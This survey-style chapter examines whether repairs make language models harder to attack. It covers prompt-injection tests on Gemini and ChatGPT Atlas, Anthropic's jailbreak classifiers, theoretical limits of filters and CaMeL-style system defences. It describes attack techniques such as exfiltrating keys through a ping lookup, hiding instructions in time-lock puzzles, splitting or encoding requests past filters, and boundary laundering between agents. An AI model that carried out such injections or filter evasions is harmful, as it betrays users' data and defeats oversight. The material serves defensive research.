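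Explaining why an attack works can also suggest a repair. Mao and colleagues wrote a patch for each family, such as checking authorisation before a privileged action. Together the patches reduced AHA's success rate on AgentHazard by 41 percentage points, to about 35%. This was another static evaluation, because Mao and colleagues replayed the earlier attacks without letting AHA search for ways around the patches. *CAITLYN* (2026), in which agents write rules to block prompt injection, did test an attacker who could read the rules. The attacker rewrote attacks that the rules had blocked, and 38 of 113 got through before the system updated its rules again.

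## Does the cycle of attack and repair make deployed models harder to break?

Companies that host language models repair them repeatedly, and attackers keep finding ways past the repairs. Whether the models become harder to break depends partly on how difficulty is measured.

### Existence, success rate and cost

A researcher can ask whether any attack exists, how often a single attempt works, or how much time, money and skill an attacker needs to succeed. A repair can greatly improve one of these measures and leave another unchanged.

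If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. If a repair lowers the chance to 0.1%, 100 attempts succeed about 10% of the time, but 1,000 attempts bring the figure back to 63%. The repair makes no difference to whether an attack exists, but it raises the average number of attempts needed from 100 to 1,000. That increase matters little if attempts are free, but if the company bans an account after each failure and a new account costs $5, the attacker's expected bill rises from about $500 to $5,000. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, make a similar point about automated hacking, which can be profitable even when most attempts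 fail.

Real attempts are seldom independent. A 1% success rate could mean that one request in 100 always gets through and the rest never do, so repeating a failed request would be pointless. But an attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts.

### The order of moves

The outcome also depends on who has to commit first. Suppose there are two attacks and two defences, and each defence is designed for one of the attacks. The table gives the attacker's chance of success.

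| | Defence against A | Defence against B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10% | 90% |
| Attack B | 90% | 10% |

An attacker who sees the defence before choosing will pick the attack it does not target and succeed 90% of the time. If the defender sees the attack first, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time. If neither can see the other's choice, both do best by tossing a coin, and the attacker succeeds 50% of the time. If the defender instead chose the defence against A 60% of the time, attack B would succeed 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58% of the time.

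The attacks and defences are equally good in all three cases. Researchers who test a published defence normally let the attacker move second, as Nasr and colleagues did with the twelve defences they tested. A company that hosts its own model can respond to an attack it has seen, forcing the attacker to find another. But if the company switches from one defence to the other, the old attack works again, so it needs repairs that work together to make lasting progress.

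### Photographs that cannot be changed

Some people alter their photographs before posting them online so that companies can't use them for facial recognition. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested two programs that do this, Fawkes and LowKey. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times. Both make small changes to a picture so that a recogniser trained on it will fail to identify the same person in later, unaltered pictures. This is a form of poisoning, so the person posting the pictures counts as the attacker and the company as the defender.

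The researchers used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. One standard recogniser misidentified people 8% of the time if their photographs were unaltered, and 55% to 77% of the time if they had used one of the programs. The researchers then defended the recogniser as a company could, by running the programs on pictures of half the celebrities and training it to treat the altered and original versions alike. People who had used the programs were then misidentified no more often than the average person. This defence is much easier than ordinary adversarial training, because the company has already collected the photographs, so their alterations cannot adapt to the new model.

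A company could also wait for better recognisers. An updated version of Fawkes from April 2021 fooled the recogniser it was designed against every time, but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP, a general-purpose image model from OpenAI. Nobody had designed MagFace or CLIP to resist these programs.

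Updating Fawkes does not protect photographs that were altered by the original version. When half of a person's pictures had the original alterations and half had the updated ones, the recogniser that the update had completely defeated was wrong only 6% of the time. The original alterations did not work on this recogniser, so it could use those pictures to identify the person.

These experiments used clean image datasets, and only one person at a time altered their photographs, which may have made the company's task easier. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that even a perfect program for altering photographs could not help people whose unaltered photographs are already online. They conclude that there can be no arms race here, because the company always moves last. Someone who wears a disguise in front of a camera moves last instead, because the recogniser is already in place and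 the wearer can design the disguise to defeat it.

### Defences that respond during an attack

A company that hosts its model can also respond while an attack is under way. The detector that Eykholt and colleagues tested only flags runs of similar queries, but a company can also alter the model's responses. This kind of active defence complements training that makes the model more robust.

An attacker can study a fixed rule and get around it, as happened in the padding attack on that detector. An attacker can also use reinforcement learning to find a pattern of queries that gets around an active defence, and the defender can use the same method to adjust the defence. A test that holds either side fixed will therefore be misleading when both sides can learn.

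In such a contest, the average success rate of attacks depends on how quickly each side responds to the other. Suppose the attacker in the two-by-two game needs nine days to find the attack that works, and the company needs one day to respond. Over each ten-day cycle, attacks succeed 90% of the time for one day and 10% of the time for nine, an average of 18%. If the company needs nine days and the attacker one, the average is 82%.

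### Google and OpenAI attack their own agents

Developers can gain time by finding attacks before outsiders do. Google attacks each version of its Gemini model and uses the results to train the next. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which a user's conversation with Gemini contains private information, such as a passport number. The user asks for a summary of an email or calendar invitation that contains an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the private information to the attacker. The attacker does not know what the user and Gemini have discussed, so the same injected text has to work in many conversations.

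At least one of three automated attacks succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.0 more than 70% of the time in every setting. Finding a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

Google then generated thousands of successful attacks and paired them with responses in which the model ignored the injected instructions and completed the user's task. It trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. When the researchers replayed 1,799 test cases with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table shows each method's best success rate at stealing a passport number.

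| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Beam search adds strings of random tokens, while the other two methods write ordinary language. The average of the six success rates fell from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the best method, and TAP attacks through the calendar still succeeded almost every time. Google's training examples included the email function but not the calendar function, so the model may have learned less about resisting attacks in general than the average suggests. TAP also needed 2,160 queries to find its best calendar attack on Gemini 2.5, compared with 4,320 on Gemini 2.0, so by this measure the repair did not make the attack harder to find.

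Telling Gemini not to reveal private information, in a simple warning placed after the untrusted text, helped much more in the calendar test. TAP's success rate fell to 6.2%, compared with 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 with the warning alone. However, the warning could interfere when a user does want to share private information, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it would work less well against attacks that take several steps.

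The tests covered only the core model, without the other protections in Google's products. Gemini 2.5 also differs from 2.0 in many ways besides this training, so the comparison does not isolate the training's effect. Shi and colleagues found that greater capability did not by itself make models more secure, and that models better at following instructions can be easier to attack.

They also found that adapting an attack to a defence does not always make it stronger. They tried three attack methods on eight defences for Gemini 2.0. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adapted attack worked at least as well as one developed on the undefended model. In the other eight it did worse, perhaps because the defence gave the attack's search poor feedback, as gradient masking does.

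OpenAI has a similar process for Atlas, a browser whose agent can read web pages and click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says the aim is to find and repair weaknesses before criminals use them. OpenAI trained an automated attacker with reinforcement learning. ITPro reports that the company then trains new versions of the agent against the best attacks the attacker has found, giving priority to those that still succeed.

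eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes one of the attacks. The automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and the agent, which was supposed to write an out-of-office reply, sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained an update directly on attacks like this one. If the updated agent no longer sends the resignation, that is useful to know, but Google's results show how little it may say about the next attack. OpenAI itself says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

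### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reported that when developers train a model on their own attacks, a larger collection does not always make the model more secure. The researchers used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to attack agents built on two small open models. Both tools use reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes prompt injections. The researchers kept every injection that worked and trained the agents to resist them.

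On the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. PISmith also collected more working injections, 7,132 compared with RL-Hammer's 4,282. The researchers then attacked the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo cases using three methods not used in the training, two of which could make around 250 attempts per case. The table shows how many of the 40 cases the most successful method succeeded on. Its last column is for the researchers' own tool, PIPETTE.

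| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitating correct behaviour | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitating correct behaviour | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave a weaker defence than RL-Hammer's in three of the four tests, but only one gap was large. The other two were differences of one case and two cases. On Llama-8B, PISmith's collection was only slightly larger than RL-Hammer's, with 1,783 injections against 1,671. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the results come from cases already known to be vulnerable.

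He and colleagues think that the tools mostly collected many rewordings of a few techniques. Once a tool has fooled the agent by claiming that the user's task is finished, it can earn more reward by repeating the claim in other tasks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers had already found that their tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026), which proposes another tool for finding prompt injections, also cites this problem.

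PIPETTE rewards new techniques instead. One language model describes the techniques in each successful injection, and another judges how well the techniques already found explain a new one. If E is that score, from 0 to 1, the extra reward is

r = s · (1 − E),

where s is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it failed. A successful rewording with a score of 0.9 earns 0.1, while a successful injection that relies on something new and scores 0.2 earns 0.8. The program updates its list of techniques regularly, so the attacker cannot keep earning the reward for the same discovery.

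PIPETTE's collections were the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama-8B, and they produced the best defence in all four tests, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. The techniques in PIPETTE's collections also explained a separate set of attacks much better than those in RL-Hammer's, with average scores on Qwen3-4B of about 0.60 and 0.20 respectively. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because PIPETTE had trained its attacker to do well on the same kind of score, and nobody has checked the scores against human judgement. He and colleagues do not claim that a lack of variety was the only cause of the differences.

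They also developed a better training method that teaches the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. With both parts of PIPETTE, attackers making around 250 attempts per case succeeded in at most 4 of the 40 cases on each of the three models tested. Before the training, attackers had succeeded in 37 cases on one of those models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The hardened Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 65% compared with 62%.

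However, the attacks came from a small model that had no instructions for defeating PIPETTE, and a stronger attacker might do better. The researchers also completed only one round of attack and repair, whereas a company would have to train a new attacker against the repaired agent and repair it again.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has repaired its defence against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons several times. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that check what a user asks and what the model answers. The filters' "constitution" is a list, written in ordinary language, of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates training examples from the list, so the company can respond to a new threat by changing the list and retraining the filters.

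The filters are meant to stop *universal* jailbreaks, meaning strategies that work on most forbidden requests in a subject. Someone without expertise would need many correct and detailed answers to make a weapon, so an occasional success would be of little use. Stopping universal jailbreaks is a more modest goal than preventing every harmful answer, and it is easier to test.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

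The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later, practical version increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone refused 14%. The results from thousands of hours of human attacks are for the prototype, not the later version.

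*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers then learned to hide a request by splitting it up, or to have the model disguise its answer so that a filter reading only the answer would miss the meaning. Anthropic therefore built a filter that reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but took 50% more computation, so the company added a lighter first filter that passes only suspicious conversations to the heavier one. In the final version, the first filter is a simple calculation on signals the protected model already produces while writing its answer.

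People attacked all four systems. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one strategy got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Queries by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Running cost relative to the first system | Ordinary queries refused |
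|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. The evidence that security improved is weaker, because the final version's low rate is based on only one discovered vulnerability. At the first system's rate, attackers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in the same 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three newer systems, less than half the first system's rate, which is somewhat stronger evidence of progress. The comparison is still rough, because the systems protected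 different versions of Claude and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes between rounds.

The number of vulnerabilities per query is also a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it. The time taken to find the first one is a better measure. Attackers found four strategies that got the first system to answer all eight questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each. They found one such strategy for the second system, after 100 hours. Nobody found one for the final version in about 1,700 hours of work, though one person found a lesser vulnerability after 30 hours.

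Results also depend on who is attacking. Nobody in Anthropic's paid programme found a strategy that got the third system to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for it.

### Hours of expert effort

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks leading companies' models with their cooperation and records how long its experts need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the earlier model and more than 7 hours on the later one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. It has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

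The two times measure slightly different things. The expert took ten minutes to find and apply an already public attack on the earlier model, and seven hours to invent the new attack that the later model required. If someone published the new attack, the next person might need only minutes, until the company repaired the weakness. The comparison also covers only two models, and the times depend on the skill of one team.

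Progress has been very uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. A company's report of strong protection against biological misuse may therefore be accurate even if a user can get the same model to say something offensive within minutes.

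Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' work on their defences rather than to smarter models. In data from a public contest, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. Companies have concentrated on biological misuse, where the possible harm is severe. AISI suggests that subjects with fewer legitimate uses may also be easier to defend, because a strict filter blocks fewer ordinary requests.

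Attacks can become easier again when attackers improve their tools. Davies said that AISI's own attacks had become more sophisticated each time defenders made progress. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert work are a less useful measure of an attack's difficulty once a program can do much of the searching. A defender would also need to know how many queries the program makes and whether the company would notice them.

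None of these repairs helps much with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can cheaply train away a model's refusals and switch off any filters that came with it. A developer that finds a weakness can release a new version, but it cannot change the copies that people already have. Others can study the defences in those copies for as long as they like, just as they can with photographs posted after being altered with the first version of Fawkes.

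## Can restrictions outside the model limit what a successful attack achieves?

Some attacks still work on repaired models, so a company that deploys an agent has to consider what happens after an attack succeeds. The model only produces text. Ordinary software turns that text into actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the company can program this software to block some of these actions.

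### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security at the point where it acts. The paper takes the systems side in the older dispute over how to frame the problem.

Christodorescu and colleagues want the software around an agent to work like an operating system, which runs programs that may be faulty or malicious. An operating system checks each program's requests to open files or use the network, and it has to stay safe whatever the program requests. They want the agent's software to do the same, without assuming that the model resists manipulation or even shares its user's aims.

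The parts that still have to work correctly form the *trusted computing base*. They include the operating system, the software that isolates the agent, the security policy and the *reference monitor*, a component outside the model that permits or refuses each action under the policy. A smaller trusted base leaves less to attack.

Christodorescu and colleagues take their principles from decades of work on conventional systems. An assistant that summarises a company's invoices can illustrate them.

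- *Least privilege* means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. The assistant needs to read one folder, and has no need to send email.
- *Complete mediation* means that the reference monitor checks every request. If it checks outgoing email but not the web addresses of images, an attacker can send data out through an image.
- *Tamper resistance* protects the trusted base. The assistant must not be able to edit its own list of permissions.
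- *Secure information flow* covers what happens to data after the assistant has legitimately read it. The assistant may be free to read bank details and to visit websites, but it must not put the bank details into a web address.

Designers enforce the last of these through *information-flow control*, labelling data by origin or sensitivity and restricting where it may go. Christodorescu and colleagues add a fifth principle, designing for human error, because users approve requests they do not understand and administrators write policies that are too permissive.

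### Eleven attacks on agents

Christodorescu and colleagues applied these principles to eleven attacks on real products. For three of the attacks, they name different principles in their summary than in their descriptions, so the table's last column includes every principle from either.

| Target | What the attack made it do | Principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hide private data in a link for the user to click | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
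| Devin (coding agent) | Put its whole file system on a public web server | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin, second attack | Send stored secrets to an outside server | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude Code (coding agent) | Leak keys through a network command that needed no approval | Least privilege, information flow |
| Cursor (code editor) | Leak secrets after reading a planted ticket | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance, information flow |
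| ChatGPT's memory | Store an attacker's instructions and send out later conversations | Least privilege, tamper resistance, information flow |
| Amp (coding agent) | Change its own settings so that it could run an attacker's code | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek's chatbot | Run a script in the user's browser that stole a login token | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Command-line tools | Print hidden codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Complete mediation, information flow |
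| ChatGPT Operator (browser agent) | Copy personal details from a logged-in site to an attacker's page | Information flow, human error |
| A computer-use agent | Copy a command from a web page and run it | Least privilege, information flow, human error |

The attack on Claude Code shows how a small gap can defeat a sensible policy. Anthropic required the user's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. `ping` looks up the computer's name on the network before contacting it, and the planted instructions put the stolen keys into that name, so the lookup sent them out.

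Information flow appears in every row partly because the principle is so broad that almost any attack breaks it by stealing data or letting an outsider's text direct an agent. Rehberger, one of the paper's co-authors, first reported ten of the eleven attacks, so the collection reflects one person's interests. The attacks are demonstrations by researchers rather than known crimes.

Nobody has rebuilt these products on the five principles and attacked them again. Christodorescu and colleagues say that several of the fixes would be incomplete or would make the agent less useful. For example, if the computer-use agent had to ask the user before pasting web text into a terminal, the user would have to judge each command.

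### Why a filter may not be enough

A filter also sits outside the model and is much easier to add than a new security architecture. Attackers have bypassed many filters, but a better one might still stop them. Two theoretical papers study whether there are limits that apply to any filter.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters that judge what a text means. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given kind of behaviour. So no filter can always tell whether code that a model reads or writes is harmful. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so does not strictly apply to real computers. But the long struggle to detect malware suggests that the problem is hard in practice too.

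Their second argument concerns disguised answers. If a user has the model encode its answer with a rule that the user can reverse, the encoded text gives the user the same information as the original, so the filter ought to block it too. However, any harmless sentence could be a forbidden text in some code. A filter that has only the answer, and no information about which codes the user knows, must therefore block everything or nothing.

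The proof assumes that the model can apply any code accurately and that the user might know any code. In practice, an attacker has to choose a code without knowing the forbidden answer, so they could not use most of the codes in the proof. A filter that also checks the request might detect the encoding rule, and Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result does not cover such filters.

The third argument, called *mosaic prompts*, is that an attacker can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards, without encoding anything. Ransomware, for example, contains a function that encrypts files, which many legitimate programs also need. The attacker has to know how the parts fit together, so the method helps a competent programmer more than a novice.

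Attackers later used both disguised answers and split requests against Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic responded by building a combined filter, which helps against disguised answers but not when an attacker collects the parts in unrelated conversations.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to study filters that are weaker than the model they protect. Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. A toy version uses two secret primes, 7 and 11, whose product is 77. The answer is

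2^(2¹⁰) mod 77,

meaning the remainder after starting with 2, squaring ten times and dividing by 77. An outsider has to do the squarings one after another, and gets 16. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. The exponent 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, and 2⁴ is also 16. With enormous primes and millions of squarings, the maker still finishes quickly but nobody else knows how to.

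The attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, then disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. To do this, the attacker takes a program that writes innocent prompts by making many random choices of wording, and uses those choices to encode the puzzle. A model built for the purpose can recover the choices, solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. Until the puzzle is solved, the prompt is indistinguishable from an innocent one, and a filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve it.

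The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide one, that the filter is much faster than the model and lacks full access to its internals, and that the model is specially built to look for puzzles. It shows that a model can exist that no such filter can protect, but it doesn't show that any commercial model is like this. The theorem also doesn't cover Anthropic's latest first-stage filter, because that filter uses signals from inside the model.

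Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real losses. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a flaw that people had considered theoretical. They also prove a similar result for filters that check a model's answers, even when the filter has more computing time than the model. That result assumes that harmful answers are hard to recognise, as might be true of a long business plan that subtly discriminates against some customers.

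Both papers describe worst cases and give little information about how much effort an attack takes, so they are consistent with evidence that good filters add hours of expert work to one. The limits they describe matter most for chatbots, where the text itself can be the harm and there is no later action to block. For models connected to tools, Glukhov and colleagues recommend access control, which can contain an untrusted input without detecting whether it is malicious.

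### Sending Bob a document

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") is the best-known attempt to apply this idea to agents. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses a CaMeL example in which a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user says that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Suppose an attacker can edit those notes.

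1. **Planning.** The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. **Running the plan.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, executes the program line by line. It opens the notes and stores their text in a variable without showing it to the planning model.
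3. **Reading.** A second model reads the notes and returns an address and a document name in a fixed format. It has no tools, so an instruction in the notes cannot make it send or delete anything. It can still return the wrong address.
4. **Labelling.** The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it inherits their label as untrusted. The document's label lists the people who have access to it.
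5. **Checking.** Before the email goes out, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool. This is a short function that examines the recipient, the attachment and their labels, and then allows or denies the action. It might allow the email only if the recipient already has access to the document, and otherwise ask the user.

Willison's original proposal had the two models but not the labels or the policy. The table shows what the labels and the policy in step 5 add against three changes an attacker could make to the notes.

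| Change to the notes | Two models alone | Two models with labels and policy |
|---|---|---|
| An order to forward all the user's email | No effect, because the plan has no such step | No effect |
| The attacker's address in place of Bob's | The attacker receives the document | The interpreter blocks the email or asks the user |
| The name of a different document that Bob may read | Bob receives the wrong document | Bob receives the wrong document |

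### CaMeL's guarantee

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's main guarantee as *control-flow integrity*, which means that the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. If the plan contains alternatives, such as sending a reminder if the meeting is tomorrow and doing nothing otherwise, untrusted data can determine which one the agent follows, but it cannot add a step. The policies then restrict the data that goes into each step.

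Like a certified defence for an image classifier, this guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker words the injection, but only under certain conditions. The user's request must be genuine, the policies must be correct, and the interpreter must be free of mistakes. The guarantee also does not cover whether the agent's reports are true. An attacker who edits a document can still make the second model produce a false summary of it.

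### Tasks that agents no longer complete

CaMeL's planning model must write its program before it sees any of the data, which makes some tasks harder or impossible. Debenedetti and colleagues reported in the June 2025 revision of their paper that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite 67%, the figure from the first version.

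Other researchers have measured much larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw itself completed 59. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly written cases. CaMeL let through the fewest attacks (2.5%, compared with 17.5% without a defence) but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks.

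Differences in models and setup probably explain part of the gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of the data each tool returns, because the planning model cannot write code to handle a reply in an unspecified format. Debenedetti and colleagues had done the same in the original tests. A rerun without these descriptions would make CaMeL look worse than it is.

The choice of tasks matters even more. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information, whereas all 60 tasks in their own test suite do. For example, a shopping site might unexpectedly ask for a login code, which the agent must then fetch from an email. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models for which they report full results, and no attack succeeded. An undefended agent based on GPT-4o completed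 53% of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 38% of the time.

Li and colleagues designed their tasks to need exactly what CaMeL cannot do, so its score of zero is little guide to how it would perform for a typical user. If a share q of a user's tasks need steps that the planning model cannot foresee, CaMeL can complete at most a share 1 − q of the tasks. On AgentDojo, q is about 6%. It might be close to zero for a company that uses an agent to process expense claims, and very high for a person who asks one to plan a holiday.

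CaMeL lowers task completion less when the underlying model is stronger. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, with a separate CaMeL agent for each kind of work. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These tests ran without data policies, so they measure only the effect of planning in advance.

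Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL with and without its policies. In one category of attack, 138 of 141 injections succeeded against one model when the policies were off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

### Agents that give orders to other agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, one of which delegates to the rest. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in this arrangement, even if every agent uses CaMeL correctly.

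In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. A coordinating agent gets the data from a database agent, then passes a summary to a notification agent. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating and database agents treat the planted text as data and follow their plans. But the coordinating agent puts the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats everything in that message as a trusted request from its user. The notification agent sends the Slack message and then emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

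Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They prove that a group of two or more agents cannot have control-flow integrity if any of their tools returns untrusted data and the agents can freely pass results to one another.

The proposed solution gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, which must not depend on any tool's output. The other carries data with its labels, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees that data. The interpreter enforces the separation.

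They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with the two channels. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeLs used boundary laundering. On the maintenance tasks, the second channel lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

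The attack rates alone are weak evidence, because the suite's standard attacks never worked on GPT-5.5, even without a defence. The argument for the two channels rests mainly on their design. Shumailov co-wrote both this paper and the original CaMeL paper, so this is not an independent test, though it did expose a serious gap in the earlier work.

### Turning a vague request into a policy

A reference monitor can only enforce a policy that someone has written. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs. An agent, however, gets its task from a sentence the user types, and the task may change as the agent works. A request such as "Sort out my travel for the conference" does not specify which websites the agent may visit, how much it may spend or who may see the user's passport number.

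A language model could turn the request into a policy, but the policy might not match what the user meant, and the reference monitor would enforce it anyway. Christodorescu and colleagues regard this as an open problem and want a translator that produces rules in a formal language, with some limit on how far those rules can differ from the user's intent. A program cannot simply check whether the rules match that intent, because words such as "sensitive" have no fixed meaning.

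Li and colleagues found signs of this problem in Progent, a system that updates an agent's permissions during a task. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on their suite from 38% to under 2%, but also cut the task completion rate from 53% to 7%. It had difficulty choosing permissions when there were many tools, and its errors accumulated until it blocked almost everything the agent needed.

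A system can instead ask the user to approve actions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary people can manage such policies, and Debenedetti and colleagues themselves warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Tallam and Miller suggest reserving the strictest checks for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as payments and emails, and letting an agent read harmless data freely. This would interrupt people less often, though they have not tested it on users.

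Some rules apply to a whole task rather than a single action. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that wants an agent to close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeL checks each action as it happens, so it has no natural way to require a later action. CaMeLoT uses software to check every path the planning model's program could take before the program runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT can also use a language model to extract rules from a user's request, which brings back the risk that a model misunderstands the request.

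### Labels that spread too far

Ordinary software can easily carry labels along with data. If a program adds two numbers, the result depends on both, so it gets both labels. A language model, however, processes everything in its context together, and nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced a given sentence of its output, so the only safe assumption is that all of them did.

Suppose an agent reads a public web page and then a confidential payroll file. Everything it writes from then on counts as untrusted and confidential, even a note to the user's spouse about dinner. A strict policy would stop the agent from sending the note, because the note might contain payroll data and text on the web page might have influenced its content. After the agent reads a few more documents, the policy would block almost everything it tries to do.

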